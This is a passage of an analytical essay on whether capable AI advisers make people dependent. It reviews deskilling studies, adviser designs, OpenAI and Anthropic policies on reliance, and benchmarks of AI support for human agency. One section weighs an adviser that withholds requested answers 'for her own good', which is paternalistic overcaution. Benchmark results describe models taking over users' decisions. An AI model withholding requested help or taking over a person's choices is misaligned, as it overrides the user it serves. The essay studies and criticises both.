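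In the study's second period, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients when they used AI, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Deskilling could explain this if it also affected their work with AI, but so could a change in the patients or the workload.

Two other studies found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 per cent of patients before they used AI and in 27.2 per cent after they stopped, a difference that could easily be chance. Less experienced doctors found more while they had AI. After they stopped using it, they did about as well as before, after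 adjustment for differences such as the patients' age.

The Norwegian trial has weaknesses too. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, so the trainees' improvement from ordinary experience could have hidden harm from AI. Three trainees did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. But the trial was large enough that its results make a fall as steep as the Polish one unlikely, at least on the slightly different measure it used.

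*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) describes one centre in Japan that installed AI in half of its examination units and collected data from 2021 to 2023. Detection without AI didn't decline there, and it improved among doctors who were already good at it. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian study, told Scientific American that confirming deskilling would take more research.

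On balance, this evidence doesn't show that experienced doctors generally lose the skill within months. Even if AI did cause the fall in Poland, the doctors may still have had the skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. A doctor used to waiting for the marks may look less carefully on a day without them. Such a change in attention is probably easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

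### Brain recordings and questionnaires

The most famous study in this area, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), gives some of the weakest evidence. In three sessions, 54 people wrote essays while electrodes on their heads recorded brain activity. A third used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine and a third used no tools. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how strongly activity in different parts of the brain is linked. They also struggled to quote from essays they had finished minutes before, and felt less ownership of them.

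People can't be expected to quote sentences they didn't write, so a fourth session was a better test of lasting harm. In it, some of the ChatGPT group wrote without it and some of the unaided group used it for the first time. Only 18 people took part. Those who stopped using ChatGPT had weaker brain connectivity than the unaided group had in its third essay, but stronger than in its first.

This was their first unaided essay in the study, so the fairest comparison seems to be with the other group's first essay, and that comparison shows no sign of damage. However, this group had already covered the topic, which may have made the essay easier to write.

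Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* that a study like the one they critique needs about 159 participants to be reliable. They also find that *Your Brain on ChatGPT* contradicts itself about which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session. The search engine group quoted about as well as the unaided group, which doesn't fit the idea that relying more on any tool makes people lose more ability.

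Questionnaires have a different problem, because people can easily mistake a report of less effort for evidence of reduced ability. *Study Finds That People Who Entrust Tasks to AI Are Losing Critical Thinking Skills* (Al-Sibai, 2025) describes a Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University survey of 319 people who use AI at work. They gave over 900 examples of using it and said how much critical thinking each had involved. Those who trusted the AI more reported less critical thinking.

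The headline goes well beyond the survey's findings, because the survey relied on people's own accounts and didn't test whether their skills had changed. A manager who skims an AI summary of a routine meeting is thinking less about that meeting, perhaps sensibly, and may be as able as ever to think hard about something else. The researchers warn that automation can leave people "atrophied and unprepared" for unusual cases, because it removes the routine ones they would have practised on. This is plausible, but a survey taken at one point in time can't show it.

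Favero and colleagues cite another study that did test critical thinking, and people who relied more on AI scored lower. However, people who find such thinking difficult have more reason to rely on AI. Relying on AI could also weaken their thinking, so the two effects could reinforce each other. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) calls this a "cognitive debt cycle", in which students hand over their thinking, get worse at it and then hand over more. The paper presents the cycle as a possibility, but it did find that senior students and those with more experience of AI weren't reliably more careful, which is some reason to doubt that people grow out of the habit.

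### When people learn more with AI

AI can also teach very well. Favero and colleagues cite a trial in which students with a specially designed AI tutor learned more than twice as much as students in an active-learning class, in less time. The result is impressive because active-learning classes usually work better than lectures. It is also direct evidence against any general claim that AI help makes people less able.

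But people can do better work with AI without becoming more skilled. Shen and Tamkin cite research in which people did better with AI on tasks such as writing a performance review or a welcoming email, but did no better than before when they next worked alone. Similarly, the Norwegian trainees found more polyps while the AI pointed them out, but showed no clear gain once it was gone. Neither group seems to have been harmed, but they didn't learn much either.

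*AI Cosmos* (2026) reports a small trial in which 54 students each used one of three AI systems to learn programming. Two of the systems refused to give complete solutions, so students had to do part of the work, as they would with a tutor. Students made the largest gains with one of these two, which also let them run and fix their code. Every student used AI, so the trial doesn't show whether they would have learned more without it, but the result fits the pattern among Liu and colleagues' hint-seekers and Shen and Tamkin's more curious programmers.

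Premise 3 should therefore be narrower than its supporters usually make it. People tend to learn less when AI does the part of a task that would have taught them something, and they may learn more when it guides them through that part. Better answers don't by themselves determine which happens, although an AI that can finish any task gives people more opportunities to skip the part they would learn from.

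### From sums and scans to running a life

None of these studies measured whether people became worse at choosing their own aims, weighing decisions about their lives or resisting bad advice. Shaw and Nave's experiments with puzzles came closest to measuring resistance to bad advice, since many participants followed the chatbot's wrong answers. But participants could consult the chatbot at the time, and the experiments did not test whether months of using one had made anyone easier to mislead.

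Researchers could test this by giving people an AI adviser for six months and then showing them, and a similar group without one, plans that conflict with something each person has said she wants. If those who had used the adviser noticed fewer of the conflicts, that would be much better evidence for premise 3 than how people do on fraction problems.

For now, we can only infer from the existing results how AI affects self-direction. The safest inference is that people who let AI take over a subject will find it harder to judge advice about that subject. Shen and Tamkin's AI group did worst on debugging, the skill a programmer needs when AI gives her faulty code. Someone who has never learned how mortgages work will likewise have trouble seeing what is wrong with a bad recommendation about one. But she can still ask a second adviser, so she may remain in charge of her life while knowing little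 about mortgages.

Saying that people lose judgement in general is a much bigger claim than saying that they lose one skill. Margondai and colleagues cite research in which people who had relied more on GPS had poorer spatial memory, including in a three-year follow-up, and treat this as part of a gradual surrender of autonomy. They admit that the evidence is "convergent rather than conclusive". Even if it were conclusive about navigation, people who rely on GPS can still choose where to go. Strong chess players aren't known for making better personal decisions, such as whom to marry, and there is no obvious reason why losing a skill like theirs should make anyone's decisions worse.

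Persistence may carry over more widely, because most hard decisions require it. The woman with the job offer has to put up with not knowing what to do, perhaps for weeks, and a chatbot could end the discomfort in seconds. If quick answers made people less willing to stay with hard questions of every kind, premise 3 would have real support. But Liu and colleagues' participants were skipping exercises they had no reason to care about, and someone who quickly gives up on a fraction can still persist with a question that matters to her, such as what to do about her mother.

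A person may also keep all her abilities but stop trusting them. Tests of skill could miss this harm, which matters more for self-direction and, on Mackenzie's account, would itself reduce her autonomy. Favero and colleagues quote a student who said "I will never be better than AI", and describe a cycle in which students who use AI to avoid difficult work become less confident and so use it more. But the evidence for this cycle is limited, and students who already lack confidence are more likely to turn to AI.

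Kosmyna and colleagues asked people whether their essays felt like their own, which sounds close to this, but Stanković and colleagues point out that the question was about authorship. A person who says an essay isn't really hers after ChatGPT wrote most of it is right. It would be more worrying if she felt the same about a decision she had made herself.

Practice may also build less skill at life decisions than at fractions, because the feedback is slower and most people choose a career or a spouse only a few times. If making such choices teaches people little about which option will turn out best, they lose little of that skill by asking for advice. But choosing does teach them what they care about and how much, and they could miss that if they asked only for an answer.

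Young people have the most to lose. Liu and colleagues point out that although a calculator can do fractions, children need to understand them before they can learn algebra. Small decisions may similarly prepare people for large ones. A teenager who works out for herself how to apologise to a friend, and sees how the friend takes it, presumably learns something she will need in a marriage.

A woman of fifty who starts asking a chatbot about everything has decades of such practice behind her. If her judgement declines, she can probably recover it faster than she first acquired it. Someone who had asked a chatbot since the age of ten might have much less to recover. None of these studies followed children as they learned to make decisions, so this is a guess. But it fits what researchers know about practice better than the idea that capable adults will forget how to run their lives, and Altman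 was worried about young people.

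## Whether dependence follows from an adviser's capability

In the experiments on learning, people who used the same chatbot did better or worse afterwards, depending partly on whether they had asked it for hints or for answers. The infantilisation argument, by contrast, treats deference and decline as consequences of the adviser's capability. A simple calculation shows how far apart two people with equally good advisers could end up.

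### Two ways to use the same adviser

Suppose a woman often has to judge whether an insurer's offer is fair. By guessing, she would be right 50 per cent of the time. She is now right 80 per cent of the time, a margin of 30 percentage points over guessing, and her AI adviser is right 95 per cent of the time. Suppose also that she loses a fifth of her remaining margin with each year she goes without practice. These figures are invented and only illustrate how the process could work.

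If she takes the adviser's answer every time without thinking, her margin over a coin toss falls from 30 points to 24 after one year and to about 3 after ten (30 × 0.8¹⁰). By then she would be right about 53 per cent of the time on her own. The adviser's lead over her would have grown from 15 points to about 42, even though its accuracy had not changed.

The same adviser could instead ask for her answer before giving its own, and then explain where it disagrees. If she accepted its corrections, her final answers would still be right 95 per cent of the time. Because she would have practised on every case, she could also still get 80 per cent right alone, and she might improve by learning from her mistakes.

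| Years | Right on her own, if she only takes answers | Adviser's lead | Right on her own, if she answers first | Adviser's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 80% | 15 points | 80% | 15 points |
| 1 | 74% | 21 points | 80% | 15 points |
| 5 | 60% | 35 points | 80% | 15 points |
| 10 | 53% | 42 points | 80% | 15 points |

Answering first takes time. Two minutes' thought on each of three decisions a day comes to about 36 hours a year, nearly a working week. That seems a lot for choosing phone tariffs, but perhaps not for decisions about money or health.

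Her skill also helps her check the adviser. If their mistakes are unrelated and she is right 80 per cent of the time, she disagrees with it on 23 per cent of decisions. The adviser is wrong in about one in six of those, so her disagreement is a good reason to look again. After ten years of only taking answers, she would learn almost nothing from disagreeing, because the adviser would be wrong in about one in 18 of those cases, barely more than its usual one in 20.

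She would also find it harder to leave. At the start, she would do better alone if the company let the adviser's accuracy fall below 80 per cent. After ten years, she would do better staying with the adviser even if its accuracy fell to 60 per cent, much like Forster's people with their failing Machine.

She could also become dependent on an adviser that is worse than she is. Suppose it is right only 75 per cent of the time, and she follows it because it is quick. After a year her own accuracy would have fallen to 74 per cent, so the same adviser would now be better than she is.

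Her skill therefore depends on how much she practises, whatever the adviser's accuracy. The adviser's capability matters because it affects how tempting it is to stop practising. If the adviser were right 81 per cent of the time, ignoring it would lower her accuracy by one percentage point, but at 95 per cent, ignoring it lowers her accuracy by 15. Once she has decided to accept its corrections, thinking first doesn't make today's answer better. Whether she still does so depends on how impatient she is, what the slower version costs, and which version the company makes the default.

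People on Altman's side of the argument can reply, with good reason, that a more capable adviser is also better at more kinds of decision. Thinking for two minutes before asking the AI is manageable for three decisions a day, but for 50 it would take an hour and 40 minutes. Even with the best design, people will have to let more skills go as AI improves. They can still choose which ones to keep, and most could give up comparing phone tariffs without much loss.

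The rate of decline in this example may also be far too high. In the Norwegian trial, experienced doctors' skill did not clearly fall after they stopped using AI. If the woman lost a twentieth of her margin each year instead of a fifth, she would still be right 68 per cent of the time after ten years.

More importantly, the example covers accuracy but not the choice of aims. If an adviser first asked the woman with the job offer for her own view, she would at least have a chance to form one, but the adviser could sensibly correct only the facts she relied on.

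### Whether a wise adviser would hold back

A sufficiently wise AI adviser would presumably hold back some answers so that people kept thinking for themselves, as a good piano teacher leaves the difficult bars to her pupil. It would foresee that its quick answers would leave the woman at 53 per cent, count that as a harm, and start asking her what she thought. On this view, an adviser that makes people helpless is giving bad advice, however good each answer is, so better advice would eventually solve the problem by itself.

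This reply is right that an adviser's quality shouldn't be judged one answer at a time, but an adviser can foresee a harm without acting to prevent it. A casino may understand better than anyone what its machines do to regular customers and still let them play. An AI system could predict its users' decline very accurately and still give quick answers, because people approve of them and developers train on approval. Whether it withholds them depends on what its developers have trained it to do, and greater capability doesn't guarantee that they have trained it well.

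Suppose a woman asks an AI adviser whether to accept an insurer's offer, and the adviser could answer but declines to until she has tried to work it out herself. It has put its own judgement of what is good for her above her request. An adviser that decides how much she should decide for herself is still a guardian, even if it is the kind Tocqueville preferred, which prepares people for adulthood.

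Teachers and parents are also a poor comparison because a pupil signs up for lessons and can stop, and parents lose their authority when their child grows up. An adult who wants to know whether her insurer is cheating her hasn't asked for a lesson, and an adviser that stays far ahead of its users would have no obvious date on which to stop educating them.

This objection is strong against an adviser that secretly holds back or that she can't overrule, but much weaker if she chose the arrangement. She might tell the system to ask for her view first on money and family, but to answer directly on travel and tariffs. It would be enforcing her own rule, like the assistant that blocks the gambler's transfers, and she could change the rule whenever she liked.

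Most people never change their settings, however, so whoever picks the default will largely decide for them. This is true whether the default is to ask first or to answer immediately, and no third option avoids influencing users. A company can at least make its choice visible, explain it, and let people switch with one tap.

Someone who has already lost confidence in her judgement may switch to instant answers and never switch back. The adviser could respect that choice or override it, and neither is entirely satisfactory, but it has many options in between. It can do what a friend might do, which is to ask what she thinks before answering, and ask again next month, without taking charge of her decisions.

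The objection is weakest for children, because they already have guardians. Few people would object if parents or schools gave a ten-year-old an adviser that made her try first.

### Chess and Go

The computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, and DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Programs far stronger than any human now run on an ordinary phone. If people gave up a skill whenever a machine surpassed them at it, chess and Go should have been among the first to decline.

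People kept playing Go after programs surpassed them, and many got better. In a 2023 analysis, Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined millions of moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. The players made better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. They also made more moves that nobody had tried before, and these were better than earlier novelties. So they seem to have learned more from the programs than how to copy them.

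Chess players typically use the programs in the way that preserves skill in the worked example. They play a game unaided, and afterwards the program shows them, move by move, where they went wrong. At tournaments they have to work this way, because the rules forbid help during play. Top-level correspondence chess, in which players have days to choose each move, allows computers during the game. Nearly every game at that level ends in a draw, and it is hard for a person to add much. The programs are equally strong in both forms of chess, but the rules give people very different roles.

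Most of life has no rule against taking advice. A chess player who lets a program choose her moves has missed the point of playing, but someone who lets a program check her mortgage has usually got what she wanted, and she would not want her bank to forbid it.

Another difference is that tournament players aren't disadvantaged by thinking unaided, because their opponents must do the same, but a programmer who thinks unaided falls behind colleagues who use AI. One of the dependent respondents in Milton and colleagues' survey described much the same pressure.

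Chess players also get clearer feedback than people making life decisions, because a program can show exactly which move threw away a winning position but can't show how marrying someone else would have turned out. And the players we can observe are those who kept playing. The Go player Lee Sedol retired in 2019, saying that even the best human player now faced an opponent nobody could defeat.

Chess and Go show that people can keep and even improve a skill when machines are much better at it, which counts heavily against the idea that an adviser's capability alone makes people helpless. But the players were helped by rules, rivals and precise feedback. People who want to keep their judgement about money or relationships would have to find substitutes for these, and a well-designed adviser could be one.

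### Designs for advisers that support judgement

*Design Sketches* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, describes five possible AI tools: content feeds that people would still endorse weeks later, personalised courses, briefings on the main trade-offs in a decision, a coach that helps people reflect, and a "guardian angel" that warns them before they do something they might regret. Forethought says the ideal is often to inform people's decisions well rather than take them over entirely.

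The coach would do most of its thinking out of the user's view and let her do most of the talking. It would help her separate what she wants from what she thinks she ought to want, and push back when something seemed wrong. Forethought suggests starting with questions such as whether to take a new job that means moving to another city.

The guardian angel is closer to paternalism. It would monitor a person's email, messages and documents for signs that she was, for example, about to send something unkind while tired. It could then do nothing, show a small visual cue, ask a question or give an explicit warning, and it could also alert someone she trusts. The choice would remain hers, at least in the version Forethought wants. Forethought warns about similar tools that would constrain or manipulate people.

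Several of the tools in these sketches would aim at what people endorse later, which is a strength. The content feed, for instance, would ask users after a few days which items had been worthwhile. This would partly correct for approval that people give too early, though Forethought admits that people may struggle to say what they want.

The sketches are a rough research note and report no tests. Forethought also expects adoption to be difficult, because many people wouldn't seek these tools out, and those who would gain most from the coach may be among the least willing to reflect. A guardian angel that raised too many false alarms would be annoying. Greater capability would help here, since a system needs good judgement to know when to stay quiet.

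Philosophers have proposed similar advisers for moral questions. Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu suggested one that would apply the user's own principles and tell him which option fitted them best. In 2020, Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers argued instead for a Socratic assistant, which would question the user's reasons, point out contradictions and missing facts, and leave the conclusion to him. If someone asked whether to report a colleague for fiddling expenses, the first adviser would give a verdict that he might accept without thinking, while the second would make him say why he was hesitating.

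But questions can also steer people. Plato's Socrates often leads his companions, one small agreement at a time, to a conclusion he seems to have had in mind from the start. If an AI system asked the woman with the job offer ten questions about her mother and one about her career, it would in effect be advising her, and she might find this harder to notice than a plain recommendation.

### What happened when researchers tested such designs

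One approach is to make people slow down before they accept an answer. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard with 200 people recruited online. The researchers tested "cognitive forcing functions", obstacles meant to make people think, such as a checklist or a timer that prevents a quick reply. When the simulated AI gave deliberately wrong suggestions, people did better with these obstacles than with explanations of the AI's reasoning.

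But the participants disliked these obstacles. The psychologist Giuseppe Riva told Communications of the ACM that doctors and lawyers may put up with them, but that people usually abandon consumer products that demand mental effort, however much those products would improve their decisions. The obstacles also gave the most help to people who already tended to reason carefully, so those most likely to accept a wrong answer may have gained least.

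Friction in an AI tool helps only if it makes people think, and some kinds don't. Microsoft's *Tools for Thought*, a research project on AI that supports thinking, describes a small study in which 12 programmers chose names for parts of their code. They chose more predictable names when they could see an AI assistant's suggestions, even if they had to type each suggestion out themselves. Retyping took effort, but it came after they had already seen an answer.

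In another of the project's studies, 24 people drew up shortlists with AI suggestions, and some of them saw short critical comments on those suggestions. Those who saw the comments questioned and changed the suggestions more, and their shortlists were more varied. The greater variety suggests that people were using their own judgement, though it doesn't necessarily mean they chose better. Microsoft concludes that people get frustrated by too much friction and ignore friction that is too slight.

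*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of the worked example. The study had 21 people, most of them experienced investors, manage an imaginary portfolio for a cautious 40-year-old. Each participant used two assistants, in random order, at different points in the task. RecommendAI told them which funds to buy or sell. ExtendAI asked them to write down their own plan and reasons, then commented on what they might have overlooked. Both assistants ran on GPT-4o, so differences in the results weren't due to one underlying model being more capable than the other.

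| | RecommendAI | ExtendAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time on the task | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Trades that reflected the assistant's influence | 45% | 23% |
| Participants who said it gave them new insights | 67% | 52% |
| Participants who found it helpful | 71% | 81% |
| Participants confident in their decision | 86% | 67% |
| Participants satisfied once they saw the outcome | 43% | 67% |

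ExtendAI's users took twice as long and spent about half of that time writing out their plans. They took nearly as long as they had in an earlier round without AI, although in that round they were also learning to use the trading platform. So thinking first used up most of the time that AI could have saved these participants.

In return they seem to have made decisions that were more their own. Reicherts and colleagues measured RecommendAI's influence by counting recommended trades and ExtendAI's by counting departures from the original plan, so the two percentages are only roughly comparable. The portfolios were slightly better spread across countries with ExtendAI and across sectors with RecommendAI. With 21 people, these differences are too small to mean much, and the researchers did not test them statistically.

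People felt surer of their decisions when the AI had recommended what to do, but were less often satisfied after seeing the results. A later paper, *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (Zhang and Reicherts, 2025), adds that participants tended to blame RecommendAI for disappointing outcomes and appeared to feel more ownership of the decisions they made with ExtendAI. Participants split evenly on which assistant they preferred overall. Friction is therefore not always unpopular, at least among people who know something about the subject and have agreed to take part in a 90-minute study.

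Supporting people's own thinking doesn't always take longer than giving them a recommendation. Zhang and Reicherts describe an earlier experiment on how pilots choose another airport when they can't land where they planned. Pilots' main difficulty is gathering information from many sources, so one version of the AI kept an updated table of nearby airports and highlighted possible problems at each. Pilots with the table took about as long as those who got a recommendation, and were less prone to rely on AI when they shouldn't. Pilots who had both decided fastest, because they could check the recommendation against what they already knew.

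This suggests a better adviser than the one in the worked example. A system can do the tedious work, such as finding and sorting the facts, and leave people the part that requires judgement. For the woman with the job offer, it could collect the rents, the train times and the new employer's accounts, and then ask her what she made of them.

More capable AI should be better at asking questions that help people think through their own decisions. In one study that Zhang and Reicherts discuss, a chatbot asked experienced investors questions about trades they were planning, which led them to consider points they had neglected. But it followed fixed rules, and some of its questions had little to do with what the person was thinking about. A modern language model can respond to the person's reasons. It can also answer their original question instantly, so greater capability also improves the tempting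 alternative of an AI that just gives people answers.

People who know least about a subject may benefit least from AI tools. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Kittur and colleagues, 2025) summarises a workshop of 56 researchers and designers. One study presented there looked at students who used AI to find errors in code. Students who already understood the problem asked specific, planned questions and did better, while the others asked vaguer questions and followed the AI down unproductive paths. Asking a beginner for her own answer first won't help much if she has no idea where to start, so she may need an explanation or a worked example before she can try.

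Tankelevitch and colleagues regard the effects of prolonged use as an open question. These experiments can't answer it, because they mostly lasted one session and measured the decision at hand. None tested whether people who used a tool such as ExtendAI for a year would be better at investing alone than people who had used RecommendAI. The worked example assumes they would. That assumption fits the trial in which a tutor-like chatbot partly protected school pupils' learning, but nobody has shown that it holds for decisions about people's own lives.

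### What companies' rules say about reliance

Two large developers have published rules on how their systems should handle people who rely on them. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* says the assistant should help users build tools for navigating the wider world "rather than overreaching and making decisions for them". In its example, a user writes that she isn't sure she likes her boyfriend any more and asks whether to break up with him. In the approved reply, the assistant says that only she can decide and asks when her feelings started to change. In the reply that breaks the rule, it tells her yes and says that asking the question shows the relationship is over.

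OpenAI gives the section containing this rule its highest level of authority, so neither users nor companies that build on its models can override the rule. That protects people from an app that profits by deciding for them. But someone who has thought about her relationship for a year and wants a blunt opinion can't turn the rule off either. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI says it prefers rules that users can override because it wants to avoid being paternalistic. A rule they can't override raises the guardian problem again, because the company is deciding for users what kind of advice they can get.

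A milder reading would lessen the difficulty, because the assistant could say what it would weigh most heavily, or which facts in her story seemed worrying, and still leave the decision to her. Friends often do this, and it would help her more than a string of questions.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, uses a more flexible test. It allows reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection", for example when someone wants a piece of code and doesn't want to learn to write it. Claude should act differently if the person has said she wants to improve her skills, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in her interest. Claude should also avoid encouraging excessive engagement, and be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is.

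This test handles most of the hard cases well. Under it, the sailor can rely on GPS and the patient on antibiotics, and it explains what is wrong with an adviser that keeps a lonely person talking. But Claude has to guess what a user would endorse, often from one conversation. Anthropic recognises the danger of guessing too boldly, and in its document it calls paternalism and moralising disrespectful.

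The constitution suggests that Claude imagine the same message coming from 1,000 people and choose the best reply for all of them. This works well for dangerous requests, where a few malicious users can justify a refusal, but it is harder to apply to reliance. If 1,000 people ask whether to send a message to an ex-husband, most may want a second opinion, while a few now ask about every message they send. Anthropic distinguishes someone who asks for direction on minor decisions from someone who delegates all of them. Claude could often tell these people apart only from their earlier conversations, which raises privacy questions.

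Both companies concede that their models don't always follow these documents, and OpenAI describes its document as evolving. The rules are still evidence that developers can influence how much users rely on a model, since a company that believed capability alone produced dependence would have little reason to write them. But companies can change these rules, and their products may work against them. OpenAI's Dots, for example, can present finished work before the user has thought to ask for it.

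### Measuring whether AI systems support people's agency

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests AI systems on six kinds of behaviour related to human agency, using language models to write users' questions and grade the answers. It found low to moderate support for agency, with large differences between developers. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but scored lowest on avoiding manipulation of users' values. More capable models did not consistently do better or worse. If capability itself made AI systems take over people's decisions, we would expect a clearer pattern.

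In October 2026, a larger test, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), ran 48,540 conversations between ten leading models and simulated teenagers and adults. Another language model then judged whether each conversation showed a particular helpful behaviour or avoided a particular harmful one. Human experts reviewed a sample, and most of them agreed with the model's verdict in 83 per cent of cases.

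The models did worst at helping people learn. They showed the desired behaviour in 46 per cent of those tests and avoided the harmful behaviour in only 16 per cent. On agency and purpose, the figures were 56 and 44 per cent. In one conversation, a simulated user was considering two jobs, and the assistant began with a recommendation. In another, a student was writing a psychology paper, and the assistant analysed and interpreted the data for her.

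On average, the models behaved slightly better with teenagers than with adults. But they were 27 percentage points less likely to suggest small steps that teenagers could try alone, and 10 points less likely to encourage them to reflect on their own reasoning. If practice in youth matters as much as it seems to, these are the kinds of help that could do teenagers the most good.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues call capability a poor proxy for a model's effect on people, though their test didn't measure capability. Their scores fit that view fairly well. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did slightly better than Claude Opus 5, from the company's larger and more expensive line. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scored highest on psychological outcomes, and the three lowest scores came from models that anyone can download and run. If stronger models were naturally worse for people, we would expect nearly the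 opposite, although the big companies may spend more on training their models to behave well.

An important weakness of these benchmarks is that someone had to decide in advance what good support looks like. One ImpactBench measure fails an assistant for giving examples that replace the user's own work, but a tired parent writing a party invitation may want exactly that. In another set of tests, about AI systems imposing their judgement on a user's plans, the ten models showed the harmful behaviours every time, which may mean that the standard was too strict.

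A simulated user also can't become dependent. *ImpactBench* measures what advisers do in six exchanges, while a person's judgement may change over years. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) proposes measuring the person, taking a baseline and then checking whether repeated AI support leaves her more or less able to act alone. Warning signs would include making fewer attempts of her own, becoming distressed when the system is unavailable, and repeatedly handing over decisions she could reasonably make herself. Companies could already look for fewer attempts and repeated handovers in the records of consenting users, and compare people whose adviser asks for their view first with people whose adviser simply answers.

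## From dependent individuals to a dependent humanity

Premise 4 of the infantilisation argument is that people's losses add up across society and generations until they are hard to reverse. Lost abilities don't automatically add up this way. Most people can't repair a boiler, but they get by because plumbers can. For the premise to hold, one person's reliance on AI has to make it harder for other people to manage without it. This could happen if children never learn to decide, if institutions stop teaching or rewarding judgement, if people who refuse the advice lose out to competitors who take it, or if a few AI models give everybody the same advice, leading them to make the same mistakes.

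### Children and the reason to learn

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, makes the best-known case that dependence could grow from one generation to the next. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he estimates that the more than 100 billion people who have ever lived spent about a trillion person-years learning and teaching, or roughly ten years each. This was necessary because written knowledge is of no use until someone understands it. Russell thinks it is becoming possible to put that knowledge into machines that can run civilisation by themselves. People would then lose the practical reason to learn and live like passengers on an endless cruise run by machines. He expects this to be very hard to reverse.

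This argument doesn't depend on adults losing skills they already have, so it isn't refuted by the finding that experienced Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss of skill after a period with AI. It does assume that people learn mainly because they have to. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, Russell argues that grades and Nobel prizes reward learning mostly because competence has been useful, and that this culture could decay quickly once it isn't. He cites children who grew up in the wild and never learned to speak as evidence that curiosity about science comes from culture. But those children had no human company at all, while a child with a chatbot still has family, teachers and classmates. Toddlers also often insist on doing things they don't have to, such as putting on their own shoes when a parent could do it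 faster.

Russell is mostly concerned with knowledge, which a few people can keep alive for a whole society. Several thousand engineers, for example, could preserve the know-how for nuclear power. But nobody can direct another person's life for them without taking it over. Rousse (2026) argues in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* that Russell misidentifies what is most at risk, which Rousse takes to be people's capacity to care about things. In Rousse's view, this capacity depends on skills people have to practise, such as committing to a project with no guarantee that it will work out.

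A whole generation could miss out on practice in making decisions if children asked AI about quarrels, friendships and how to spend a free Saturday from an early age, adults let this replace the children's own decisions, and the children didn't catch up after leaving home. Some evidence suggests that the first of these is possible. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that about two-thirds of American teenagers used chatbots and about three in ten used them daily. These figures don't show how many asked chatbots what to do, and no study has yet followed such children into adulthood.

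The loss could also grow from one generation to the next, because a father who has always asked an adviser how to end a quarrel can hardly show his son how to do it. But children learn from many people besides their parents. The children of immigrants, for example, routinely become fluent in a language their parents speak badly.

### Schools and employers

Institutions often teach judgement by giving beginners real decisions and correcting them. A law firm has its juniors read routine contracts, and after some years they can tell when an unusual one is dangerous. If AI reads the routine contracts, the firm saves money now but may run short of good senior lawyers in 15 years. It also has little reason to keep training juniors if its rivals don't, since they can hire the people it trains. Society as a whole would become dependent only if most employers made the same saving and nobody else took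 over the teaching.

Something like this has already happened to manual skills. *When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) cites a study of pay and employment in more than 160 countries that linked technological change since the 1950s to a fall in craft jobs in manufacturing. New workers then had fewer places to learn a craft. A society can lose a skill this way even if no worker forgets it, though in this case many people moved into work that required other skills.

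The staff who remain may also become less useful. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) warns that people who only supervise an AI system can lose track of what it is doing, miss anomalies and be unable to step in when it fails. Engineers saw this problem with autopilots long before chatbots existed. Rousse worries that if AI agents handle scheduling and reminders, colleagues will get less practice at making requests, keeping promises and repairing trust after breaking one.

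Schools are resisting, however. In May 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that sales of blue books, the paper booklets American students use for handwritten exams, had risen by more than 30 per cent at Texas A&M University and by nearly 50 per cent at the University of Florida. Universities have the value of their degrees to protect. No institution has a similar stake in whether people can decide whom to marry, so the ability to make such decisions could decline without any institution noticing.

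### Pressure to take the advice

Competition could push even people who want to keep deciding for themselves to follow AI advice. This would happen if the advice produced visibly better or faster results and people lost work, customers or partners by refusing it. The programmer who felt that hours of unaided effort now brought little benefit was describing the start of this pressure. Krook discusses a theory of how dependence reinforces itself, in which firms adopt a technology because it is efficient, their workers lose skills, and the firms then have to rely on the technology more.

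People face less competitive pressure to use AI in private life than at work, but other people's choices can still limit their own. Krook writes that the chief executive of the dating app Bumble has explored having chatbots "date each other" to test their users' compatibility. If nearly everyone on an app used such a chatbot, a woman who preferred to read profiles and write her own messages might find few people to answer her.

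Safety can also create pressure to rely on AI. Krook cites insurance data on Waymo's driverless cars, which had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. With figures like these, insurers could charge human drivers more, and governments might one day keep them off some roads. That reasoning depends on the harm drivers do to others, so it gives no comparable reason to overrule a woman's choice of career.

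Competition can also reward people who think for themselves. If all other investors follow the same flawed recommendation, the one who spots the flaw makes money. Employers may pay more for someone who can catch an AI system's mistakes, at least where mistakes are expensive and are discovered quickly.

Russell describes this as a tragedy of the commons, in which each person does what makes sense individually and everyone ends up worse off. It may seem pointless for any one person to spend years learning what machines already know, but if everyone reasons this way, humanity loses its autonomy. This is a commons problem only if one person's learning benefits others, and a simple calculation shows how it could.

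### When everyone asks the same adviser

Suppose 101 townspeople vote on whether an old bridge is safe. Without help, each would be right 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They can all consult the same AI adviser, which is right 95 per cent of the time. Any voter who relies on it becomes much more accurate, but the majority becomes less accurate as more voters follow it.

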